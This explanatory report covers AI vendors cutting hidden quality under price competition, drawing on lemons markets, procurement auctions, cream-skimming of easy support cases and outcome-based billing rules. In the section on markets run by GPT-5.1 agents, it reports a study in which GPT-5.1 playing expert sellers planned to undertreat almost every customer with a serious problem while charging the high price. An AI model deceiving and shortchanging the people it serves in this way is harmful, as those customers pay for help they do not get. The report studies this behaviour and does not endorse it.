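# How AI vendors compete on cost by choosing easy work and lowering safety standards

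## What AI vendors sell and what buyers cannot see

An AI vendor is a company that sells the use of an AI system to many buyers, whether or not it built the underlying model. Most of what vendors sell today is built on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write computer code or, as "agents", use other software to carry out tasks with many steps. The buyer usually sends requests over the internet and pays for the answers that the vendor's computers send back, without receiving the model itself. Buyers can compare prices in minutes, but it is much harder for them to find out how a vendor produced an answer or how often its answers go badly wrong. A vendor that wants to undercut its rivals can therefore save money in ways its customers may never notice.

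### Who sells, and how they charge

Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their own models and sell access to them. Some developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such an "open-weight" model and charge for it. The talk *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Fradkin, 2025) names DeepInfra, Fireworks, Cerebras and Groq among the specialist hosts that do this. Resellers, such as Amazon's cloud business AWS, offer other companies' models on their own platforms. AWS matched a round of OpenAI price cuts on the day OpenAI made them (*Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models*, 2026). Companies that make finished products, such as customer-support agents, often buy model access from one of these other vendors, and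 their customers may not know which model is answering.

Vendors usually sell by the token, a short piece of text, often a few letters or a short word. They quote separate prices per million tokens for input (what the buyer sends) and output (what the model writes). Output costs five to six times as much as input at the three largest American developers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Vendors charge less for input that they have recently processed and kept in a cache. This discount matters for coding agents because they reread the whole earlier conversation at every step. Cache reads account for 96 to 99% of what such an agent spends on tokens, according to Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

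Subscriptions charge a monthly fee and cap use instead of billing by the amount used. Google cut the price of its entry plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June 2026 (PYMNTS, *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers*, 2026). Under outcome pricing, the buyer pays for each result, such as a resolved customer query. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that she would like business customers to pay only for completed work (Roytburg, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, 2026).

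What a vendor gains by economising depends on how it charges. A vendor that bills per token earns more when answers run long, while one that charges a flat fee or a fee per result bears the cost of every extra token.

### One request, from question to bill

Suppose a clothing retailer buys a support agent from a product maker, and a shopper asks it whether she can return a jacket after five weeks. Before sending her question to the model, the product maker's software adds instructions, the shop's returns policy and the conversation so far. Every line adds input tokens, so leaving out half the policy saves money on each request. The omission causes harm only when a shopper asks about the missing half.

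The software sends this bundle to an endpoint, the online address through which a buyer reaches a particular model at a particular vendor. A program there called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and the count depends on the tokenizer. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, noted that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 turns the same text into about 30% more tokens than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. The price per million input tokens fell by a third, from $3 to $2, but English text that cost $3 to send to the older model costs about $2.60 to send to the new one, a saving of about 13%.

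Many vendors use a smaller program to filter requests for signs of misuse, and some filter the answers too. These filters take computing power, and strict ones turn away some honest customers. Strictness also varies between models from the same developer. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* explains that the company gave this model looser cybersecurity filters than the stronger Fable 5 because it judged the model less dangerous. That reason is defensible, and Anthropic published it. If a vendor loosened a filter to save money, the retailer would see no difference in the answers.

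A router may then choose which model answers. Routing can save a lot of money because model prices differ so much. After the cuts of July 2026, OpenAI's most expensive GPT‑5.6 model cost 25 times as much per input token as its cheapest. If those prices roughly track the cost of serving, a vendor that sends four in five requests to the cheap model spends about 23% of what it would spend sending them all to the expensive one. The cheap model may answer a question about a jacket well. Routing becomes a problem when the cheap model gets a question that is too hard for it, or one from a buyer who has paid for the strong model by name.

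A vendor can run a model on fewer chips by using quantization, which means storing the model's numbers at lower precision. A model of 100 billion numbers takes up 200 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per number and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. The quantized model keeps the same name. The loss of quality may be negligible or may appear only in certain kinds of work, so a buyer cannot detect it from one good answer.

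How long the model works on its answer also matters. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and more reasoning tends to help on difficult problems. Anthropic lets users of Sonnet 5 set an "effort level" that controls the tradeoff between cost and performance. In a finished product, the maker usually picks the setting, and a maker that charges the retailer per resolved query has a reason to pick a low one.

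Some vendors also employ people to read a sample of conversations or to approve answers before they go out. If the product maker cuts its reviews from one conversation in twenty to one in a hundred, nothing changes on the retailer's screen. The retailer sees only the text of the reply, how long it took to arrive and the bill.

### Quality that shows and quality that does not

Economists have names for the problems this creates, and a car repair garage illustrates all of them. *Adverse selection* occurs when buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad, so the good sellers leave the market. If drivers cannot tell a careful garage from a careless one, they pay both the same, and the careful garage closes first because its work costs more. *Moral hazard* is a seller's temptation to cut effort or quality that the buyer cannot observe. A garage that has agreed a fixed price for a full service can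 save half an hour by not checking the brake lines. A *credence good* is a service whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after receiving it. A driver who pays for a new gearbox gets back a car that runs, but cannot tell whether the old gearbox only needed oil.

An AI service is partly a credence good and partly an ordinary product. Buyers can see its speed and price, and whether its answers read well. Caoui (2025), an economist at the University of Toronto, studied people's choices between pairs of model responses and found that their tastes differed mainly over readability, length, tone and formatting. People also preferred models that scored higher on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability. But a preference between two answers reflects typical performance, which is the easiest part of quality to notice.

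Rare errors are harder to detect. Suppose the support agent gives a seriously wrong answer once in 1,000 conversations, and a hidden cost cut by the vendor raises this to once in 500. If the retailer checks 200 conversations, it has an 82% chance of finding no serious error before the change and a 67% chance afterwards, so it will probably find none in either case. To have a 95% chance of catching even one error at the original rate, it would have to read about 3,000 conversations. Most buyers also don't have a second vendor running alongside for comparison. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model.

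Resistance to misuse is even harder to observe, because a retailer has little reason to attack its own support agent. When someone else does, the victim may be a third party who never bought anything. Buyers also hear about the filter's wrongful refusals but not about the fraud it misses, because customers who get help with fraud don't complain. Developers can test for such things, and some publish the results. In Anthropic's own automated audit of misbehaviour, Sonnet 5 did better than the model it replaced but somewhat worse than the more expensive Opus 4.8, differences that few buyers could have detected from their own traffic.

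### How hard vendors now compete on price

Competition on price, which buyers can see, became fierce in the summer of 2026. The table lists the main pricing moves of July and August, in dollars per million input tokens, as PYMNTS and Woolf record them.

| Date | Vendor and model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI, GPT‑5.6 Luna (small) | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| 30 July | OpenAI, GPT‑5.6 Terra (middle) | $2.50 | $2.00 |
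| By mid-August | Google, Gemini 3.6 Flash | $1.50 | $0.75 until the end of the year |
| 10 August | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 | $3.00, planned from 1 September | $2.00, now permanent |
| 21 August | OpenAI, GPT‑5.6 Sol (large) | $5.00 | $4.00 for three months |

The price cuts continued on 22 September, when Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) calls this an all-out price war. Roytburg reports figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price businesses paid per million tokens also fell, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by early September, partly because vendors cut prices and partly because customers moved to simpler models.

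Over a longer period, the measured rate of decline depends on what one holds fixed. The research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score, which *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports has fallen 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead tracked posted prices across the whole market from January 2025 to July 2026. The price of any one model fell about 7% a year. Adjusted for capability, prices fell about 40% a year, with a margin of error of 10 to 59%. The data did not establish a fall in the price per completed task.

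These estimates measure different things, but together they show that nearly all the savings go to buyers who keep switching to new models. Buyers know the least about the rare failures of these models.

The number of sellers has grown as well. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counted 9 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. Eight developers now offer the best performance available at some price, compared with two developers three years earlier, and a model usually holds that position for only a few months. Open-weight models add to the pressure on prices. Demirer and colleagues found them 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Few American firms have moved to them (3.6% of businesses on Ramp's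 platform use open-source or Chinese models), but the option to switch limits what sellers of closed models can charge.

None of this proves that vendors are cutting corners. OpenAI attributed its July price cuts to efficiency. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that rewriting low-level software cut the cost of serving the company's large model by 20%, and that other experiments raised the efficiency of producing tokens by more than 15%. Anthropic's September model, Opus 5.5, cost around 40% less to run than its predecessor, yet Nolan reports that it launched with a tier of safeguards that the company had previously reserved for a more advanced model. Woolf judged that the price cuts had not, on the whole, reduced output quality. He made an exception of GPT‑6 Sol, a half-price OpenAI model whose performance disappointed him and which OpenAI followed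 with a stronger version a week later. He also remarks that new models are very hard to tell apart except by subjective impression, which makes his verdict less reassuring. A lower price may come from better engineering, a thinner profit margin or a worse service, and buyers cannot tell which from the price list.

Buyers do still pay more for the strongest models, so they don't choose on price alone. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra both launched in September at $10 per million input tokens, fifty times the price of GPT‑5.6 Luna, and businesses pay Anthropic nearly twice as much per token as they pay OpenAI, according to Ramp's figures. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in a later version of their study for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, found that firms used falling prices to move up to more capable models during 2025. But the premiums are mostly for things a buyer can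 notice. OpenAI, for example, charges double for a mode of its large model that runs up to 2.5 times faster with, in its words, "no change in intelligence". Evidence that buyers will pay for speed and ability doesn't show that they will pay for care they cannot observe.

A vendor under pressure to compete on cost can lower its costs honestly, or it can exploit what buyers do not see. It can practise selective deployment, offering its system only for the tasks, inputs, places or groups where the system performs well or earns well. This is called cream-skimming when the vendor aims to take the cheap, easy cases and leave the costly ones to others. It can also practise model substitution, serving a different or cheaper version of the model than the one the buyer paid for. Finally, it can spend less on safeguards, which are the testing, safety training, filters, monitoring and limits on use that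 reduce harm from a model. Sometimes a vendor loosens these safeguards because a large customer makes that a condition of the contract.

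## How hidden quality can drive out careful sellers

The classic account of adverse selection is *The Market for "Lemons"*, by the economist George Akerlof (1970). Its example is used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. As with the garages described earlier, buyers cannot tell good from bad and pay the same for both. That price reflects average quality, so it is too low for the owners of good cars. They keep their cars, and the average quality of those for sale falls. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave Akerlof a share of that year's Nobel prize in economics, judged the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

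To see how far this can go in a service, suppose that some AI vendors sell customer-support agents, and count everything in thousands of dollars per customer per year. A careful vendor tests its agent thoroughly and pays people to review conversations. It spends 8 on each customer, and its service is worth 12 to that customer. A careless vendor spends 3, and its service, which occasionally goes badly wrong, is worth 4. If customers cannot tell the two apart, the most they will pay is the average value. Where *q* is the share of vendors that are careful, that is

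highest price = 12*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 8*q*.

If 40% of vendors are careful, customers pay at most 7.2. A careful vendor loses at least 0.8 on every customer at that price, so it leaves the market. Customers then expect only careless service, and the price falls to 4, at which a careless vendor still makes a profit of 1. Many customers would have paid 10 for careful service, and careful vendors would have sold it at that price, but the vendors could not prove that their service was careful. Akerlof counts this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose.

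Careful vendors can stay only if 4 + 8*q* is at least 8, so at least half of all vendors must be careful. If 60% are careful, customers will pay up to 8.8. A careful vendor then earns 0.8 per customer and a careless one earns 5.8.

That difference makes even the healthier market fragile. A used car is already good or bad when its owner sells it, but a vendor can decide every month how much testing to pay for. In a market of 100 vendors, one that turns careless saves 5 per customer and lowers the average price by only 0.08. It keeps nearly all of the saving, while every other vendor has to accept the lower price. Akerlof made the general point that the rewards of good quality go mainly to sellers as a group and hardly at all to the one who provides it. If 11 of the 60 careful vendors switch, the careful share drops to 49% and the remaining careful vendors can no longer cover their costs.

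With many grades of quality, the market can disappear. In Akerlof's version, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times as much, so every car should be sold. At a price of 2, owners offer all their cars, but the average quality is 1 and buyers will pay only 1.5. At 1.5, the owners of the best quarter withdraw, the average falls to 0.75, and buyers will pay only 1.125. Each round lowers the price by another quarter, and no cars sell at any price.

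Akerlof's buyers know nothing about individual sellers. AI customers can see a model's speed and much of its ability, and they pay very different prices accordingly, so his argument applies to the qualities they can't see. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, expect hidden quality to matter a good deal for AI agents, because benchmark scores are often a poor guide to performance on real work. They warn that customers may therefore adopt new agents slowly and pay less for them.

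### When the lowest bid wins

Large customers often ask several vendors to bid and give the contract to the cheapest. When better quality costs more to supply, the vendor with the worst product can afford to bid the least. In *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, Manelli and Vincent (1995) analysed such purchases when each vendor privately knows its own quality, and found that auctions are frequently inefficient. In their 1992 working paper of the same title, they wrote that awarding the contract to the lowest bidder typically gets the customer the lowest-quality product.

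In the support-agent example, suppose that 60% of vendors are careful, which is enough for an ordinary market to work. In an auction where the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, each vendor bids its cost, because it gains nothing by asking for more. A careful vendor can therefore win only if no careless vendor has bid. Manelli and Vincent found that a better alternative is often to put the suppliers in some order and make each in turn a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the first row of the table, the customer does this with an offer of 8, which the first vendor accepts whether it is careful or not.

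| How the customer buys | Chance of careful service | Customer's average gain | Joint gain of customer and vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers 8 to one vendor | 60% | 0.80 | 2.80 |
| Two bidders | 36% | −0.32 | 2.08 |
| Five bidders | 8% | −0.06 | 1.23 |
| Ten bidders | under 1% | 0.82 | 1.02 |

Each extra bidder makes careful service less likely and reduces the joint gain. The customer's own gain recovers when there are many bidders, but only because the customer is then buying careless service at close to cost, perhaps thinking the tender has gone well.

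*Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2022) shows more generally that extra bidders can leave both the buyer and society worse off in a standard auction. It finds that, under certain conditions, the best design sets a minimum price and picks the winner by lot from those who bid it. The paper also cites research on Italian public contracts, where delays and cost overruns tended to be smaller when extreme bids were excluded than when the lowest bid won. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2025) extends the minimum-price idea to cases where quality is a concern only at some price levels, and proposes forbidding bids in just those ranges. One example is custom software, whose stability a buyer may not know until long after signing.

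This argument depends on why the cheap supplier is cheap. If a vendor's costs are lower because its engineers write better software, as OpenAI said of its July price cuts, choosing the lowest bid selects the most efficient vendor, as an auction should. The hidden quality must also be worth more than it costs. If careful service were worth 8.5 instead of 12, it would create a gain of only 0.5, against 1 for careless service, and the cheap vendor would be the right choice.

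A recent simulation gives some support to each side. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a job market where language-model agents could either bid for work or skip a round to improve their skills. When the platform published the winning prices, agents undercut one another and trained less. When it paid for delivered quality instead of a flat fee, they trained more. But in a comparison of eight models, the one that won work at the lowest prices, at 55% of the client's budget on average, also had the second-best reputation score. Low bids did not mean poor work in this market, perhaps because its clients, unlike Manelli and Vincent's buyers, could see a score based on past performance and gave it more weight than price.

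### How people choose when many AI systems are bad

Akerlof assumed that buyers know roughly how many lemons are on the market. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do when they have to find this out for themselves. They recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 decisions: ten on whether a picture of skin showed signs of cancer, ten on loan applications, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the lemons 15%. A correct answer earned about 10 cents. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

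Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Half of the main groups saw only the systems' names. The other half also saw an accuracy rating, but a third of the lemons had a high rating too. A smaller group, which faced nine lemons, got enough information to identify the good system with certainty.

The second and third columns of the table follow from the design. They give the chance of a right answer for someone who picks a system at random and for someone who picks only among highly rated ones. The last two columns show the observed results. The share of decisions handed over combines the groups with and without ratings.

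| Lemons out of ten | Right answers, random pick | Right answers, using ratings | Decisions handed to AI | Extra coins per ten decisions with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 68% | 81% | 60% | 36 |
| Six | 45% | 65% | 48% | 24 |
| Nine | 23% | 34% | 33% | 8 (could be chance) |

People used the AI systems less when more of them were lemons, but they adjusted far too little. With three lemons, most participants would have earned more by handing over every decision. With nine, even someone who used the ratings perfectly would usually have done better alone, but participants still handed over a third of their decisions. Their guesses about the number of lemons were wrong in every group. The guesses did not improve significantly, even though participants learned after each decision whether the answer was right, which is quicker and clearer feedback than most real customers get.

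The accuracy ratings helped people avoid lemons without changing how often they used AI. An extra 36 coins amounts to about 1.2 more right answers in ten. Participants with ratings did about as well with six lemons as participants without ratings did with three. Full information raised earnings much more, by 91 coins per ten decisions where nine systems were lemons. People in that group still handed only 58% of their decisions to AI, although they could pick a system that was right nine times in ten.

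The experiment fixed prices and simulated the sellers, so no careful seller could leave. It therefore tests only the buyers' half of Akerlof's argument, in which buyers respond to a bad market by paying less until the good sellers leave. The results complicate that half. Participants used a market made up mostly of lemons more than they should have, which would help keep careless sellers in business. They used a mostly good market more often, but still less than would have been profitable, so careful sellers would lose some business. The sums at stake were small, and the researchers replaced the pool of systems after every decision, so nobody could return to a seller who had done well.

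### Markets run by GPT-5.1 agents

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated the sellers as well. In their markets for a credence good, four "experts" compete for four customers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 plays all eight roles. Each customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one and does not know which. Solving it is worth 10 to the customer. The expert can see the problem and chooses between a treatment that costs 6 and always works and one that costs 2 and solves only small problems. Customers have to pay even if their problem isn't solved. A customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

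An expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (undertreatment), giving the expensive one for a small problem, or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. The researchers compared a market without rules, one where customers can check which treatment they received, and one where experts must solve the problem. They gave some experts no stated goal and told others to maximise their own earnings, to care only about fairness, or to maximise the joint earnings of expert and customer.

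The first 600 markets lasted a single round each. Without rules, experts given no goal and experts told to maximise their own earnings always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price. Customers stayed away from both groups, so there was no trade, much as Akerlof would predict. When experts were required to solve the customer's problem, every customer took part.

The customers were less shrewd when they could check the treatment. An expert who earns the same profit on both treatments then has no reason to choose the wrong one. Self-interested experts set average prices of 5 and 9, which gave them a profit of 3 either way, and customers refused them. Experts with no stated goal set prices of about 4 and 7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable, and every customer accepted. The customers seem to have considered how high the prices were but not which treatment would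 earn the expert more.

The researchers then ran 15 markets of 16 rounds each for every combination of conditions. Prices fell and more customers entered. With self-interested experts and no rules, nearly all customers took part from the fourth round onwards, while the experts still planned to undertreat almost everyone with a big problem. The market settled at low prices and bad service rather than collapsing, as Akerlof's can. This resembles the support-agent example, where the price falls to 4 and the careless vendors remain.

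Letting customers recognise individual experts from round to round raised the four customers' total earnings from 103 to 184 when experts had no stated goal, but lowered them from 160 to 55 when experts were self-interested. The four would have earned 102 by staying out of the market for all 16 rounds. The experts' instructions mattered far more. In the market without rules, undertreatment fell to between 2% and 6% when experts had to pursue fairness or joint earnings.

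In an earlier laboratory experiment with the same game, human experts undertreated 73% of customers with big problems when there were no rules or reputations, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.1 with no stated goal. When customers could check the treatment, the human rate fell to 53%, but the GPT-5.1 rate did not fall. The AI results come from one model told to play a role in a game, so they are weak evidence about how AI companies behave. They are more relevant to companies that buy through AI agents, which may choose sellers by price and overlook the reasons a seller has to cheat.

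### When reputation keeps quality up

The main reply to Akerlof is that sellers want their customers to come back. He allowed for this himself by listing brand names, along with guarantees and licences, among the things that counter the lemons problem. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out the conditions under which repeat business keeps a seller honest when no court will enforce its promises.

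In the support-agent example, suppose that customers know each vendor by name and tell one another at once about bad service. A careful vendor charges *p* and earns *p* − 8 a year from each customer. If it turns careless, it saves 5 per customer for one year and then loses its customers for good. At a yearly interest rate *r*, the future earnings it gives up are worth (*p* − 8)/*r* per customer today. It stays careful only if this is at least 5, so the price must be at least 8 + 5*r*. At 10% interest, that is 8.50. The customer still gains 3.50 at that price, so the premium of 0.50 over the vendor's cost is worth paying.

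At a price of 8, which just covers the cost of careful work, the vendor would have no future profit to lose, so even perfect word of mouth would not keep it honest. A price war therefore removes a reason to be careful if vendors cut prices by giving up their margins, but not if costs fall as fast as prices, because the premium then survives.

A premium attracts new competitors, and Klein and Leffler argue that firms end up spending it on things that would lose their value if customers left, such as advertising or costly equipment that is hard to resell. These investments act as a pledge of good behaviour. By this reasoning, a developer that has spent heavily to train its own model has more to lose than a host that rents chips by the hour and runs a model anyone can download. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reaches a similar result and adds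 that the premium repays what a seller spent on building its reputation.

Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that good firms end up with more customers even when people who have used a product can judge its quality only imperfectly. Fewer of these firms' customers leave dissatisfied, and word of mouth brings in others. Customers have more trouble telling whether a vendor's premium is large enough to keep it honest because, as Klein and Leffler acknowledge, a high price may also come from inefficient production.

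Reputation does little to restrain a seller that may soon close. If a vendor has an even chance of closing each year, its future profits count for much less, and the price needed to keep it careful rises from 8.50 to 14, which is more than the service is worth. If everyone knows the date on which it will close, no premium is enough. The vendor will cheat in its last year, so customers will not pay for careful service that year. It then has no future premium to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Klein and Leffler also assume that a cheat cannot start again under a new name, but some resellers of AI models can easily do so.

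Rare failures weaken reputation in another way, because a careless vendor keeps saving 5 a year until its customers notice. If the chance that they notice in a given year is *s*, the price has to be at least 8 + 5*r*/*s*. At an interest rate *r* of 10%, the minimum price is 10 if customers have a one-in-four chance of noticing each year, and 13 if they have a one-in-ten chance. Below a chance of one in eight, the premium exceeds the customer's gain from careful service. A retailer that reads 200 conversations looking for an error that occurs once in 500 may well be below that level, especially since careful vendors also make serious errors and a single bad case proves little. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) had already shown that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay.

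Reputation may not help at all when the harm falls on other people. Suppose careful service is still worth 12 in total, but 6 of that goes to strangers, such as people a fraudster would otherwise have robbed with the agent's help. The service is then worth only 6 to the customer, less than the 8 it costs to provide. Careless service is worth 4 to the customer and costs 3. Even a customer who knows exactly how each vendor works will choose the careless one and be satisfied, so that vendor keeps its good reputation among customers. Better information for customers changes this only if someone can trace the harm back to them and penalize them for it, for example through a lawsuit or bad publicity.

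## Choosing the easy tasks, inputs and customers

A vendor can also cut its costs by leaving the expensive cases to others, while still serving every case it accepts quite well. Buyers usually see the vendor's success rate on the cases it accepted, but may not see how many it turned away. Health economists have long studied this problem, because governments and insurers often pay hospitals a set amount for each patient, regardless of the care that patient needs.

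### How the payment rule affects who gets served

*Creaming, Skimping and Dumping* (Ellis, 1998) models two healthcare providers competing for patients, some of whom cost more to treat than others. It defines *creaming* as giving too much service to low-cost patients, *skimping* as giving too little to high-cost patients, and *dumping* as avoiding high-cost patients altogether.

A provider that can bill for all its costs gives every patient too much service, while one that receives a fixed amount per patient gives too much to mild cases (creaming) and too little to severe ones (skimping). Suppose the fixed amount is $1,000, a mild case costs $600 and a severe one $1,500. The provider makes $400 on each mild patient, so it can spend some of that on extras to win the patient from its rival. It loses $500 on each severe patient, which gives it a reason to cut their care or hope they go elsewhere.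 Ellis also found that when providers turn severe patients away (dumping), skimping occurs too. A buyer who notices a vendor refusing hard cases should therefore wonder how well it treats the hard cases it accepts.

AI vendors' token billing is closest to cost-based payment, while their flat fees and outcome pricing are closer to the fixed amount. Outcome pricing puts more risk on the vendor than a hospital usually bears, since a hospital keeps its fee even when a treatment fails. A vendor paid per result earns nothing from a failure, so it spends more on hard cases and gets paid for them less often.

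In *Health Plans and Providers*, Newhouse describes a trade-off between efficiency and selection. The more of the cost of care a provider bears, the more reason it has to avoid waste, but also to avoid expensive patients. Professional conscience can soften this. In an earlier model, Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*, found that fixed payment can lead to too little care when physicians undervalue the benefit to patients relative to hospital profits. Physicians make that judgment patient by patient, whereas an AI vendor can make it once, when it writes the rules for handing off cases, and apply those rules to thousands of people.

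### A support agent that hands off the hard cases

Suppose a vendor runs a support agent and earns $1 for each case it resolves. The agent resolves 90% of easy cases at a cost of $0.20 per attempt, and 30% of hard ones at $0.50 per attempt. On average, the vendor makes a profit of $0.70 on an easy case ($0.90 − $0.20) and loses $0.20 on a hard one ($0.30 − $0.50), so it makes more money by passing hard cases straight to the buyer's staff.

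| Per 100 cases | Vendor tries every case | Vendor tries only easy cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved | 72 | 63 |
| Vendor's revenue | $72 | $63 |
| Vendor's cost | $29 | $14 |
| Vendor's profit | $43 | $49 |
| Success rate on cases tried | 72% | 90% |
| Share of all cases resolved | 72% | 63% |

The vendor can now advertise a 90% success rate, although it solves nine fewer problems. If each case that reaches the buyer's staff costs $5 to handle, the buyer's total bill rises by $36, from $212 to $248, while the vendor gains $6.

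But selecting easy cases takes work. Socha-Dietrich and Zweifel (2014), in *Creaming and Dumping*, pointed out that earlier models of hospitals tended to ignore this. In their own model, staff on a fixed salary steer severe patients elsewhere only if an hour spent steering saves more than an hour of treatment. The support vendor needs a way to recognise hard cases in advance. Turning away an easy case by mistake costs it 70 cents, while avoiding a hard one saves 20 cents. Even if it catches every hard case, sorting loses money once it turns away more than about 12% of the easy ones.

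The vendor may profit more by sending hard cases to a cheaper model than by refusing them. If that model cost 5 cents per attempt and resolved one case in ten, the vendor would make an average of 5 cents per hard case, and the buyer would see an agent that takes every case.

### What counts as a billable result

In practice, the vendor has to infer when a case is resolved, usually from what the customer does next, although the example assumed that everyone knows. Three vendors describe their rules for deciding this on their own sites: Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin; Zendesk, which also makes customer-service software; and Sierra, which builds agents for large companies and explains its approach in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*.

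| Vendor | Charges for | Does not charge for | What this rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | Answers the customer confirms; answers followed by 24 hours' silence; planned handoffs to staff | Requests for a person; unplanned escalations | Ending conversations; starting work that a person will finish |
| Zendesk | Conversations that pass an automated check after 72 hours' silence | Silence that fails the check; escalations | Conversations that read as if the problem was solved |
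| Sierra | Results agreed with each buyer | Most escalations | Whatever the contract names |

Intercom counts a conversation as a success if the shopper leaves without asking for more help, so it charges the retailer $0.99 even if she left because the answer was poor. It drops the charge if she comes back to the same conversation for more help, and it charges nothing if Fin detects her frustration and passes her to a person. If she gives up and phones the shop instead, the conversation may still count as a success.

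This can reverse the incentive in the worked example. The agent fails on 70% of hard cases. If more than about 29% of those customers leave without saying anything, and the vendor bills for them, hard cases become profitable. The vendor would then earn more by accepting hard cases and letting customers give up than by handing the cases to someone who could help.

A reply from the retailer's own staff doesn't cancel the charge either, unless the shopper has asked for more help. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, an Intercom customer writing as bosbeest asked why staff would contact someone in the same chat except to solve the problem. Intercom replied that it had described the rule wrongly at an event.

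Until this year, Intercom earned nothing when a person finished the job, even if its AI agent had done most of it. TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem* quotes the analyst Craig Durr on a case like this, where an agent checks the customer's identity, finds the order and leaves an employee with two minutes' work instead of fifteen. A vendor that earns nothing for this has a reason to avoid cases that a person will have to finish. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) gives billing disputes and subscription changes as examples of such cases, and announces that the company will now charge for handoffs that the buyer has planned. This makes difficult work more attractive to the vendor, but such a handoff costs the buyer as much as a full solution.

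Zendesk waits longer than Intercom, then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether it met the customer's request. The company bills only for resolutions "verified" this way, which should make failures that customers don't report less profitable. But Zendesk is still judging its own work, and a conversation can look successful even if a promised refund never arrived.

Zendesk uses a looser standard for the success rate it reports to buyers than the one it uses for billing. *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the rate now also includes "contained" resolutions, in which the customer asked for nothing more but the check did not confirm success. If 50 of 100 conversations pass the check and another 15 are contained, the reported rate rises from 50% to 65% with no change in the service. Zendesk told customers to expect the increase, and its dashboard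 shows the two groups separately, so buyers can still work out the old figure.

Sierra negotiates what counts as a billable result, which might be a resolved conversation, an extra sale or a customer persuaded not to cancel. The company distinguishes simple questions from problems that would normally need a 20-minute call with technical support. A contract that paid more for the harder problems would weaken the incentive to avoid them, but paying for prevented cancellations would reward Sierra when its agent makes it hard to leave. Sierra may charge per conversation for simple greeting and routing work.

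Definitions of a resolved case vary widely. *Outcome-Based Pricing Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Salesforce counts a case as resolved when the customer says so, while many call centres wait 30 days to see whether the person calls back. A price of $0.99 under one definition is therefore hard to compare with $1.50 under another. Few large buyers face this problem yet. As of July 2026, only 5% of companies buying customer-service technology had outcome-based contracts, although 76% were open to them.

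### When buyers send only the hard cases

Buyers can also choose which queries to send to a vendor. Vendors that charge per result typically charge the same for a password reset as for a query with many steps, so a buyer with mostly simple queries may pay less under usage-based pricing, as Mitchell observes. That buyer could answer the simple queries with a cheap tool and send the rest to a vendor that charges per result. Mitchell suggests a similar split, with usage-based prices for simple conversations and outcome prices for complex ones.

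In the worked example, the vendor makes a profit at $1 per result as long as no more than 78% of its cases are hard. If the buyer sends only hard cases, the vendor loses 20 cents on each and would have to charge $1.67 per result to break even. A low success rate may then reflect the buyer's choice of cases more than the vendor's ability, and a vendor that insists on a share of the easy cases may be protecting itself from a loss.

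Socha-Dietrich and Zweifel describe the same conflict in health systems where public hospitals pay private clinics to shorten waiting lists. Doctors who work in both places may send the mild, profitable patients to their private practice, which is the usual worry. Doctors who work only in the public hospital have a reason to send the severe ones, because that leaves them with less work and their hospital with more money for equipment and research. These effects partly cancel out, and the public hospital may end up with milder cases than before.

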